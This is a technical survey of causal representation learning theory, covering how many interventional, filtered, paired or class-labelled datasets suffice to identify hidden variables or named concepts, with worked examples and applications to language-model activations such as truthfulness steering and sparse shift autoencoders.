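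The do-intervention then removes the unwanted weights. It holds one true variable constant, so the learner requires one recovered variable to be constant in that dataset. The other true variables still vary freely, and any weight on them would make the recovered variable vary. Only the true variable held constant can therefore have a nonzero weight.

This argument needs no assumptions about the causal graph, which may contain loops. For a general smooth f, however, Ahuja and colleagues need many do-interventions on each variable, with each intervention fixing the variable at a different value, and they prove only approximate recovery.

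In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) restrict the hidden variables instead of f. They allow any differentiable f that never maps two different settings of the variables to the same observation, but require linear causal relations and Gaussian noise. Comparing the probability density of an observation with and without the intervention cancels the distortion f introduces and leaves a quadratic function of the hidden variables, which determines f up to a linear map. The problem then resembles the linear one, and d perfect interventions are again enough. Buchholz and colleagues also show that fewer single-variable interventions are not enough under their assumptions.

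More interventions are needed when neither f nor the causal relations have a known form. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* proves recovery from two different perfect interventions on each variable, or 2d datasets for d variables. With two variables, three datasets are enough, but only if the distributions don't match through an unlikely coincidence.

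The proof for 2d datasets requires knowing which interventions share a target, according to *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026). That paper removes the requirement by using third derivatives of the hidden variables' log-density. Its conditions require at least one causal relation to be nonlinear in at least one environment, even though nonlinearity usually makes a problem harder.

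### Targeting several variables at once

A dataset can hold more than one variable constant, which could greatly reduce the number of interventions needed. However, two variables cannot be told apart if every intervention treats them alike. A strongly separating set of interventions avoids this because, for every pair of variables, some intervention targets the first but not the second, and another targets the second but not the first.

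Binary codes give a simple way to build such a set. For eight variables, give Z₁ the code 000, Z₂ the code 001, and so on up to 111 for Z₈. Each digit then defines two interventions:

| Digit | Targets where the digit is 1 | Targets where the digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Z₅, Z₆, Z₇, Z₈ | Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, Z₄ |
| Second | Z₃, Z₄, Z₇, Z₈ | Z₁, Z₂, Z₅, Z₆ |
| Third | Z₂, Z₄, Z₆, Z₈ | Z₁, Z₃, Z₅, Z₇ |

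Any two codes differ in at least one digit, and each of the two interventions for that digit targets one of the two variables without the other. For example, Z₃ (010) and Z₇ (110) differ in the first digit, so one intervention in the first row targets Z₇ but not Z₃, and the other targets Z₃ but not Z₇. Separating d variables this way takes 2 × ⌈log₂ d⌉ interventions, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is 6 for eight variables and 20 for 1,000.

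A strongly separating set of interventions can be smaller than 2⌈log d⌉, the minimum given in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023). Each variable has a list of the interventions that target it, and a set is strongly separating exactly when no variable's list contains another variable's whole list. Sperner's theorem, a result in combinatorics, shows that the largest possible number of such lists with K interventions is the number of ways to choose ⌊K/2⌋ (K/2 rounded down) of the K interventions.

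Five interventions allow 10 different pairs, which is enough for eight variables, while four allow only 6. Thirteen interventions allow 1,716 different groups of six, which is enough for 1,000 variables, while twelve allow only 924. The table compares the numbers of interventions and excludes observational datasets.

| Variables | One at a time | Binary codes | Smallest strongly separating set |
|---|---|---|---|
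| 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 14 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 13 |

### Recovery from about log d do-interventions

Whether strong separation of the targets allows recovery depends on what the interventions do to those targets. Bing and colleagues prove that it allows recovery when the mixing is linear and the interventions hold their targets constant. They need no observational dataset and do not restrict the form of the causal relations.

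The proof counts how many variables vary in each dataset and adds up the counts. In one example, three datasets each hold two of three variables constant, so the true variables vary in only 3 of the 9 combinations of variable and dataset. If the learner has mixed the variables together, all three mixtures vary in every dataset, so the count is 9. The representation with the lowest count is the correct one.

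In the experiments, this approach recovered up to 30 variables almost perfectly. But each dataset varied only one variable and held the rest constant, so recovering 30 variables took 30 datasets. The experiments therefore tested the method but did not test whether a logarithmic number of interventions is enough.

Lee and colleagues reach their logarithmic count in the linear model X = BZ without telling the learner which variables each intervention targets. Their interventions remove both the target's causes and its noise, so they also hold it constant. The method has three steps:

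1. **Find the targets.** A variable that stays constant contributes nothing to the covariance of X, so each dataset varies only in the directions of the variables that remain free. The learner computes these subspaces and the dimensions of their intersections. A dimension of 1, for example, means that exactly one variable is free in all the datasets being compared. Together, these dimensions reveal the targets of every intervention, up to the order of the variables.
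2. **Find each variable's direction.** For each variable, the learner intersects the subspaces from all the datasets in which that variable is free. With the binary codes above, Z₁ is free in the three datasets that target the variables with a 1. The free variables are Z₁ to Z₄ in the first of these, Z₁, Z₂, Z₅ and Z₆ in the second, and Z₁, Z₃, Z₅ and Z₇ in the third. Only Z₁ is in all three, so the intersection is its direction, which is one column of B.
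3. **Find the graph.** The learner uses the directions to compute Z, then compares two observational datasets with different amounts of noise.

The second step shows why separation has to work in both directions. If Z₂ were free whenever Z₁ was free, the intersection for Z₁ would also contain the direction of Z₂.

The third step requires the noise variance of each variable to change by a different factor between the two observational datasets, such as 2 for Z₁ and 3 for Z₂. The learner looks for combinations of variables whose variance changes by exactly one of these factors. Each such combination is the noise in one variable, which equals the variable minus the contributions of its causes, so the weights in the combination show which variables are the causes. The noise may follow any distribution.

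In the model, every environment comes in two versions with different noise, so K interventions plus the observational environment give 2(K + 1) datasets, or 28 for 13 interventions on 1,000 variables. The recovery procedure uses both versions only for the observational environment. No method could use fundamentally fewer interventions, because identifying a causal graph over d variables can take on the order of log d interventions even when the variables are observed and the targets are known.

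### How much data each count requires

Identifiability theorems assume that the learner knows each dataset's distribution exactly. Lee and colleagues also bound the error from finite samples. If n is the total number of samples, p the number of observed dimensions and r the largest number of variables left free in any intervention, the average error in a direction is at most about

√(r log(pn) / n)

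times a constant. Halving the error therefore takes roughly four times as much data. An earlier bound for single-variable interventions, which Lee and colleagues cite, shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving it would take 16 times as much.

Finding the graph is more demanding. The procedure recovers every arrow correctly with probability at least 1 − 1/(pn) if the weakest causal effect is larger than a constant times √(d² log(pn) / n). Doubling the number of variables therefore requires about four times as much data, as does halving the strength of the weakest effect. A learner may need only a few datasets for 1,000 variables, but those datasets might have to be enormous. The bounds leave the constants unspecified, so they don't give a definite sample size.

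These guarantees also require that B does not map different variables to nearly the same direction. They cover only sampling error, because the model includes no measurement noise in X.

In their experiments, Squires and colleagues used between 2,500 and 250,000 samples for artificial models with five hidden variables, and the errors fell as the number of samples increased. For a model based on gene-activity data, with ten interventions and weaker effects, they used between 1 million and 100 million samples.

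### Why the same targets can fail with stochastic interventions

*Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) proves that a strongly separating set can fail if its targets keep varying. The paper studies perfect interventions that replace a variable's causes with new noise, which it calls stochastic hard interventions.

Their counterexample has two variables, one intervention on each, and no observational dataset. The two interventions form a strongly separating set, yet they can't distinguish the following models, in which all the noise is Gaussian:

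- **Model A:** Z₁ influences Z₂, with Z₂ equal to Z₁ plus noise. The observations are the variables themselves, X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = Z₂.
- **Model B:** W₁ and W₂ don't influence each other. The observations are mixtures, X₁ = W₁ + 0.5W₂ and X₂ = −W₁ + W₂.

With the variances below, which satisfy the equations in the proof, both models produce the same data.

| Target | Variances in model A | Variances in model B | Covariance of X in both |
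|---|---|---|---|
| First variable | Z₁: 12, noise in Z₂: 24 | W₁: 4, W₂: 32 | [12 12; 12 36] |
| Second variable | Z₁: 3, Z₂: 6 | W₁: 2, W₂: 4 | [3 0; 0 6] |

Do-interventions on the same targets would distinguish the models. Holding Z₁ constant in model A leaves variation only in X₂, while holding W₁ constant in model B leaves variation along (0.5, 1), so X₁ varies too. Lee and colleagues use this loss of dimensions to recover the variables. A perfect intervention that leaves some noise in its target preserves all the dimensions, so the covariance no longer directly shows which variables the intervention targeted.

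An observational dataset would also distinguish models A and B, because the variance of X₁ without any intervention is 3 in A and 10 in B. With that dataset, the two interventions would meet the conditions of Squires and colleagues' theorem. So the counterexample doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, who use both do-interventions and observational data. It also doesn't prove that a logarithmic number of stochastic interventions must fail when an observational dataset is available.

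Varici and colleagues' theorem uses d interventions and an observational dataset. Its main condition is that the vectors of zeros and ones marking each intervention's targets are linearly independent. For three variables, the targets could be {Z₁, Z₂}, {Z₂, Z₃} and {Z₁, Z₃}. Adding the first and third vectors and subtracting the second gives (1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, 0), which involves only Z₁. The method combines the changes in the gradient of the log-density the same way to isolate the effect of intervening on one variable.

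The six binary-code interventions for eight variables can't meet this condition, since six vectors can't span eight dimensions. Under this theorem, targeting several variables at once doesn't reduce the number of interventions needed, but the interventions need not be precise. Whether fewer would be enough remains open.

Recovery was also imperfect in practice. Varici and colleagues tested perfect interventions with 100,000 samples per environment and ten observed dimensions. The recovered graph averaged 0.75 errors with four hidden variables, where the true graph was expected to have about three arrows, and 9.7 errors with eight, where it was expected to have about 14.

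### Applying the counts to a language model

If X is a language model's hidden states, a researcher would create the datasets by controlling the concepts in the text. The model's weights stay the same, which helps keep f the same in every dataset. Several other conditions are harder to meet.

**The number d includes every variable behind the hidden states.** With ten named concepts, d is still larger than 10, because word choice, topic, style and much else also vary. If no intervention targets these other variables, they remain free in every dataset. Their directions would then appear in every intersection in Lee and colleagues' procedure, including those for the named concepts. Recovering only the named concepts requires different theorems.

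**The logarithmic counts require the mixing to be linear and invertible.** Each variable needs its own direction, and no direction can be a combination of the others. A hidden state with 4,096 entries can therefore hold at most 4,096 such variables, and fifteen interventions would be enough to separate them. But if the model uses superposition to store more concepts than it has dimensions, B is not invertible and the theorem doesn't apply. The results for nonlinear mixing also require that the hidden state determine every variable.

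**The interventions must hold many variables constant while the rest vary.** In the set of 13 interventions for 1,000 variables, each variable is held constant in about six, so an average dataset holds about 460 variables constant. Writing natural text that does this would be very difficult. It may also be impossible for some pairs of concepts, since no dataset can hold a city's country constant while its continent varies.

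Filtering existing text is easier than writing new text, but it isn't always equivalent to an intervention. Keeping only sentences with plural subjects holds number constant, but may also change the distribution of whatever influenced the choice of number. Ahuja and colleagues' theorem still applies to text filtered this way, but theorems about perfect interventions generally don't, because they assume that everything except the target's mechanism stays the same.

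**The concepts must behave like the variables in the theorem.** Subject number has two values, but Varici and colleagues assume variables that can take any real value, and Ahuja and colleagues assume variables whose values fill a region of space. Linear causal relations with independent noise also poorly describe how one grammatical choice affects another.

Some of the theory's difficulties would disappear because a researcher who creates the datasets already knows the targets and can use them to name the recovered variables. But even a perfect recovery would identify only the variables that generated the text and their directions in the hidden state. Only activation interventions could show whether the model uses those directions.

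## How many datasets recover only the named concepts

A researcher looking for sentiment and formality in a language model's hidden states doesn't need to recover the many other variables that shaped the text. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) therefore recovers only n chosen concepts and leaves the other hidden variables unknown. Its theorem requires n + 2 datasets, however many hidden variables there are, so recovering five concepts among 1,000 variables requires seven datasets. Recovering all 1,000 can require 1,000 single-variable interventions, although Lee and colleagues need only about log d interventions for d variables when the mixing is linear and each intervention can hold many variables constant.

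### Concepts as linear maps, datasets as filters

The observations are again X = f(Z), where Z is a list of d hidden variables and f is any differentiable function that never maps two different values of Z to the same observation. A concept is a linear map on Z. In the simplest case, this is a weighted sum a · Z, which gives the concept's value for an observation. If Z is (3, 1, 2) and a is (0.5, 0, 1), the value is 3.5. A concept with several parts has one weighted sum for each part, and n is the number of sums.

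Rajendran and colleagues assume only that the chosen concepts are linear in some representation, not that Z lists the true causes of the data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* similarly treats the "ground-truth" variables in all theorems of this kind as reference points for stating which distinctions the data can settle, rather than as the one correct list of concepts.

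To make a concept dataset, a researcher starts with an unfiltered collection, takes a noisy reading of the concept for each item, and keeps the items whose reading matches a chosen value b. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², this multiplies the density of the data by

exp(−(a · z − b)² / 2σ²)

and then rescales it. With b = 2 and σ = 1, a text with a sentiment of 2 gets a weight of 1, a text with a sentiment of 1 gets 0.61, and a neutral text gets 0.14. A filter on two concepts multiplies their weights.

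Filtering is conditioning, not intervention in the strict sense. If complaints tend to be both negative and formal, for example, filtering for negative text also makes the collection more formal. Rajendran and colleagues describe a definition closer to an intervention, which sets the concept's value and draws everything else from its overall distribution. They chose filtering because people more often collect data that way, as when hospitals admit patients by severity. The drawback is that the theorem recovers the values of the concepts but not the causal graph that connects them.

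### What the theorem requires

The learner receives the unfiltered dataset and m filtered ones. Two matrices describe the filters, with a row for each filtered dataset and a column for each concept. Where a dataset filters on a concept, M contains 1/σ² and B contains b/σ². Both contain 0 everywhere else. The theorem has four main conditions:

1. No concept is a weighted sum of the others.
2. The filters have Gaussian noise, with the same variance every time they are applied to a given concept.
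3. M has rank n, and there is a vector v for which vM is zero while every entry of vB is nonzero.
4. For every ordered pair of concepts, some dataset filters on the first but not on the second.

Any two models that meet these conditions and fit all the datasets assign the same values to the concepts, up to order, scale and a constant shift. The learner doesn't have to know which concepts each dataset filters on, because the proof shows that the data determine this.

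The third condition requires at least n + 1 filtered datasets, because if M had only n rows and rank n, no nonzero v could make the rows cancel. That number is usually enough, since Rajendran and colleagues prove that the condition holds with probability 1 if every n rows of M are linearly independent and the filter values come from a continuous distribution.

The fourth condition is the strongly separating pattern that also appeared in theorems about interventions on several variables at once. This condition alone could be met with a number of datasets that grows with the logarithm of n, but the rank condition can't.

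### A worked example with two concepts

Let c₁ be sentiment and c₂ formality, and let σ be 1. One dataset filters on sentiment, one on formality and one on both.

| Filtered dataset | Row of M | Filter values | Row of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Formality | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | 3 and 2 | (3, 2) |

For each filtered dataset, the learner computes the logarithm of an observation's density in the unfiltered data divided by its density in the filtered data. The distortion from f cancels, as it does in Buchholz and colleagues' proof, and so does the base distribution. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that log-ratios like this underlie several existing identifiability proofs that researchers had developed separately. Leaving out constants, the three log-ratios are

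g₁ = ½c₁² − c₁

g₂ = ½c₂² − c₂

g₃ = ½c₁² + ½c₂² − 3c₁ − 2c₂

The first log-ratio, g₁, depends on how far a text's sentiment is from the filter value of 1, but not on which side it lies. Sentiments of 0 and 2 both give g₁ = 0, and g₂ has the same problem with formality. A text with g₁ = g₂ = 0 could therefore have (sentiment, formality) values of (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) or (2, 2).

The vector v = (1, 1, −1) cancels the rows of M, because (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0). Combining the log-ratios in the same way removes the squares:

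g₁ + g₂ − g₃ = 2c₁ + c₂

For the four candidates this gives 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the third dataset settles which one is right.

The coefficients 2 and 1 are the differences between the filter values, 3 − 1 and 2 − 1. If the third dataset had filtered for a sentiment of 1 again, c₁ would have dropped out of the sum, and (0, 0) and (2, 0) would have been indistinguishable. If both filter values had stayed the same, g₃ would have been the sum of g₁ and g₂, and the third dataset would have added no information. This is why every entry of vB must be nonzero.

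The condition may be stricter than necessary. In this example, f is smooth, so a learner that knew g₁ exactly could follow the change in sentiment through the filter value and keep track of the two sides. Rajendran and colleagues expect that n + 1 datasets in total would be enough under suitable assumptions, but they haven't proved it.

### The earlier count of 2n + 1

An older argument requires more datasets, almost twice as many when there are many concepts. It comes from work on the iVAE, an identifiable form of the variational autoencoder, which is a network that compresses data into hidden variables and reconstructs it. Rajendran and colleagues adapt the argument to filtered data. Their version requires the matrix formed by placing M and B side by side to have rank 2n, which takes 2n filtered datasets and an unfiltered one. Two concepts need five datasets instead of four, and a hundred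 need 201 instead of 102.

The extra datasets simplify the proof because the learner can combine the log-ratios to get each concept's value and its square separately. Suppose another model fits the data with a different concept, c̃. Both c̃ and c̃² must then be sums of the true values, their squares and constants. If c̃ contained c₁², then c̃² would contain c₁⁴. If c̃ were c₁ + c₂, then c̃² would contain 2c₁c₂. No log-ratio contains either term, so c̃ can only be one of the true concepts, rescaled and shifted.

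This argument also has weaker requirements in some respects, since it allows the noise to vary between datasets and needs no separate condition on pairs of concepts. But the learner has to know n in advance.

### Tests on artificial data and on LLaMA

To test the theorem, Rajendran and colleagues trained a network to distinguish each filtered dataset from the unfiltered one. They gave its last layer the same quadratic form as the log-ratios, which pushes the network to learn the concepts. The results below are for nonlinear mixing with n + 1 filtered datasets. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average strength of the correlation between each learned variable and the true variable it is paired with, so 1 is perfect.

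| Named concepts | Hidden variables | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With four concepts, R² remained high while the MCC fell. The network had probably found the right subspace but still mixed the concepts slightly within it. Eight hidden variables are also far fewer than the thousands that might underlie real text.

The paper's language model experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used LLaMA-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. An existing method, inference-time intervention, steers a model by adding the average difference between its activations for true and false answers. The theory suggests that averaging works because differences unrelated to truth cancel out when the pairs are varied enough. Rajendran and colleagues gave more weight in this average to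 training examples that resembled the current question.

| Steering | Multiple-choice accuracy | Language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 2.16 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 2.19 |
| Average difference | 28.8% | 2.41 |
| Weighted by similarity | 29.5% | 2.61 |

A higher loss means the model predicts ordinary text less well. Weighting added 0.7 percentage points to the accuracy of the simple average but raised the loss by another 0.20. The simple average had gained 3.1 points with only a slightly larger increase in loss.

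The experiment doesn't test the n + 2 theorem. It assumes that LLaMA has already learned to represent truthfulness linearly, and estimates the direction from labelled pairs instead of recovering it from filtered datasets. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), the paper's NeurIPS conference version, also reports experiments on CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

### When every dataset filters on every concept

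The fourth condition can be awkward because it requires datasets that filter on one concept and ignore another. Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*, point out that this is unnatural in physics, where the same quantities govern a system in every experiment. They prove a version of the theorem that drops this condition and still uses n + 2 datasets.

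The datasets can all filter on every concept, as long as they differ in how strictly they do so. Suppose four collections of text filter on sentiment and formality with 1/σ² values of (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Subtracting the first from the others gives (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). These rows have rank 2, and weighting them by the vector (1, 1, −2) makes them sum to zero. As before, the same vector must not make the rows for the filter values sum to zero.

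Duffy and colleagues also show how to find n when it is unknown. The learner differentiates the log-ratios with respect to the observations and arranges the results in a matrix, whose rank is n for almost all observations.

One test used simulated damped springs. The two concepts were spring stiffness and damping strength, and the learner saw only the spring's movement over time. Networks with more outputs than necessary still showed exactly two dominant dimensions, as the theory predicts. With 5,000 trajectories in each environment, the learned concepts had an MCC of 0.90 on the filtered data and 0.71 on the unfiltered data. In a harder test, with a ball hitting a rotating rod, the MCC on the filtered data was 0.81 and varied considerably between runs.

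### Pairs of texts that differ in several concepts

Filtering requires a way to select data by concept. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts instead. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in colour, texture and attractiveness, but not in shape or object. The training data does not specify which concepts differ within a pair or how many.

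For each pair, the method subtracts one hidden state from the other. If the model encodes concepts linearly, the unchanged concepts cancel out, and the difference is the sum of the directions for the changed concepts. A linear autoencoder then learns to represent each difference using as few active coordinates as possible.

Sparsity helps because, over many pairs, the correct coordinates describe the changes with the fewest active coordinates. For example, if only sentiment changes, by 1, the change in (sentiment, formality) is (1, 0). An autoencoder that learned "sentiment plus formality" and "sentiment minus formality" would describe the same change as (1, 1), which takes two active coordinates instead of one.

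This advantage disappears if sentiment and formality always change together. A change of (2, 1) in the correct description becomes (3, 1) in the mixed one, so both have two active coordinates. If the two concepts always change by the same amount, the mixed description is sparser than the correct one, because (1, 1) becomes (2, 0). The method would then select the mixed description and treat the two concepts as one.

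Joshi and colleagues prove recovery up to order and scale under four conditions:

- The model encodes the concepts linearly.
- The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than the hidden state has dimensions.
- The changes span all the varying concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in every other concept, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

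The first part of the last condition is the strongly separating pattern again, applied to changes instead of filters. It allows nine of ten concepts to change in every pair, as long as each concept is sometimes the one that stays fixed. Concepts may also be correlated.

In the proof, the autoencoder has exactly |V| coordinates, where V is the set of varying concepts, and its sparsity limit equals the true average number of changes. A researcher would rarely know either number. In the experiments, Joshi and colleagues used as many coordinates as the hidden state has dimensions. They found that adding coordinates beyond |V| reduced the MCC substantially, although steering became more accurate.

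They compared the method with GemmaScope, a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and with linear probes trained on concept labels. The table shows the MCC for the final layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
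| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The method helped most when concepts were correlated, where ordinary autoencoders have no theoretical guarantee. On natural text the advantage was often small, and the labelled probes did better in all four cases. The score for biographies varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.21).

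The method learned an English-to-French direction from words for occupations, and that direction also worked on words for household objects. Directions from ordinary autoencoders did no better on the household words than simple baselines. However, these tests measured how close the steered hidden state came to the target, and Joshi and colleagues checked generated text only for gendered pronouns. In isolation tests by Mueller and colleagues, steering with autoencoders trained on differences still changed concepts other than the target.

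### Learning variables first and naming them afterwards

*Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) learns concepts in two stages. It first uses an existing method of causal representation learning to recover all d hidden variables from data without concept labels, in an unknown order and on unknown scales. It then uses a small labelled dataset to find which variable corresponds to which named concept.

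The second stage fits a regression for each named concept, predicting its labels from all the learned variables. A penalty (the Group Lasso) pushes the weights for most variables to zero, and the variable with the largest remaining weight is the match. If two concepts match the same variable, the method chooses the one-to-one assignment with the largest total weight.

The number of labelled examples that is enough for a correct match is

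N = 64c²s² (p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²

Here s is the amount of noise in the labels, p is the number of features computed from each variable, δ is the permitted probability of any error, and E is half the size of the true weight. The constant c depends on how strongly the variables correlate.

The number of variables appears only inside the logarithm. With p = 1, δ = 0.05, a true weight of 1, label noise of 0.1 and correlations of at most 1/28, the bound is about 2,500 labels for 10 variables and 4,500 for 1,000.

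The guarantee requires correlations below 1/14 even in the simplest case, and many pairs of concepts are more strongly correlated than that. In experiments, the method tolerated stronger correlations and needed far fewer labels. On an artificial dataset with ten variables, 20 labelled examples were enough to match every variable learned by one method.

With variables from an iVAE, 20% of the matches were still wrong with 100 labels, and it took 10,000 to get them all right. Even then, the matched variables predicted the concepts poorly, with an average R² of 0.28. The labels only match variables to concepts, so they can't improve a variable that the first stage learned badly.

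The theorem assumes that the first stage worked perfectly, so its data requirements are in addition to those of full recovery, which can depend heavily on d. The approach reduces human labelling and avoids the need to intervene on variables to find out which is which.

### Comparing classes

The theorem about filters allows almost any f but requires Gaussian filters. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) drops this and other assumptions about the form of the distributions. Its data have class labels, such as "shark" and "turtle", but no concept labels. Each class affects only some of the concepts.

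The first result covers two classes. If sharks are predators with sleek bodies, turtles have shells, and both live in the ocean, the learner can separate what is unique to sharks from everything associated with turtles, and what is unique to turtles from everything associated with sharks. It can't separate "predator" from "sleek body" with this comparison alone, because both belong only to sharks.

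To recover every concept that depends on class, the method needs what Zheng and colleagues call structural diversity. In the following example, 1 means that a class involves a concept:

| Concept | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Concept A passes because class 1 involves it and class 3 involves only B and C. Concepts B and C pass the same way, through classes 1 and 4. This is again the strongly separating pattern, which doesn't require 2n + 1 classes. If every dog breed barked and had fur, no comparison between breeds could separate barking from fur.

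The theorem also requires that the concepts be independent of one another within a class and that the learned model have no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. Without assumptions about the form of the distributions, the learner recovers each concept only up to an invertible transformation, so it might return the cube of a value instead of the value itself. It recovers concepts that are the same in every class, such as lighting, only as a group unless they meet further conditions.

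On image datasets, the method found variables that changed the sleeve length of a pullover or the heel height of a boot. Zheng and colleagues identified these variables by looking at reconstructed images. This shows that some variables were meaningful, but not that the method recovered every concept.

### The routes side by side

| Source | Data | Main assumptions | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
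| Rajendran and colleagues | One unfiltered and n + 1 filtered datasets | Linear concepts; Gaussian filters with constant noise; some filters omit concepts | n concept values, up to order, scale and shift |
| Duffy and colleagues | n + 2 datasets, which may all filter on every concept | Linear concepts; Gaussian filters of varying strictness | The same, and the number n |
| Joshi and colleagues | One collection of text pairs | Linear encoding; no two concepts always change together | A direction for each varying concept, up to order and scale |
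| Fokkema and colleagues | Data for full recovery, plus labels that grow with log d | A perfect first stage; low correlations | Each named concept, matched to a variable |
| Zheng and colleagues | Observations labelled by class | Independence within classes; structural diversity | Each class-dependent concept, up to order and an invertible transformation |

The filtering theorems require twelve datasets to recover ten named concepts, but they don't give the number of texts needed in each dataset. The theorems about filters, pairs and classes also assume that concepts are continuous, as do many theorems about full recovery, so they suit sentiment better than whether a subject is singular or plural.

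The routes also differ in how a recovered variable gets its name. Researchers who built the filters know what each one selected for, so they can name the variables from the pattern of filters. With classes, the learner recovers which classes involve each concept, and this narrows the possible names. With sparse shift autoencoders, naming comes after the directions are learned. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding each direction to the hidden state in turn and reading the text the model generates.

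A researcher who can score text for sentiment to filter it already has the labels to train a probe, which is simpler and did better on natural text in Joshi and colleagues' comparison. The filtering theorems are more useful when the data were already selected for other reasons and nobody recorded the concept's values, as with the hospital patients. Pairs are useful when nobody has labels and the concepts change in different combinations, and matching is useful when labels are scarce but another method has already recovered the variables.
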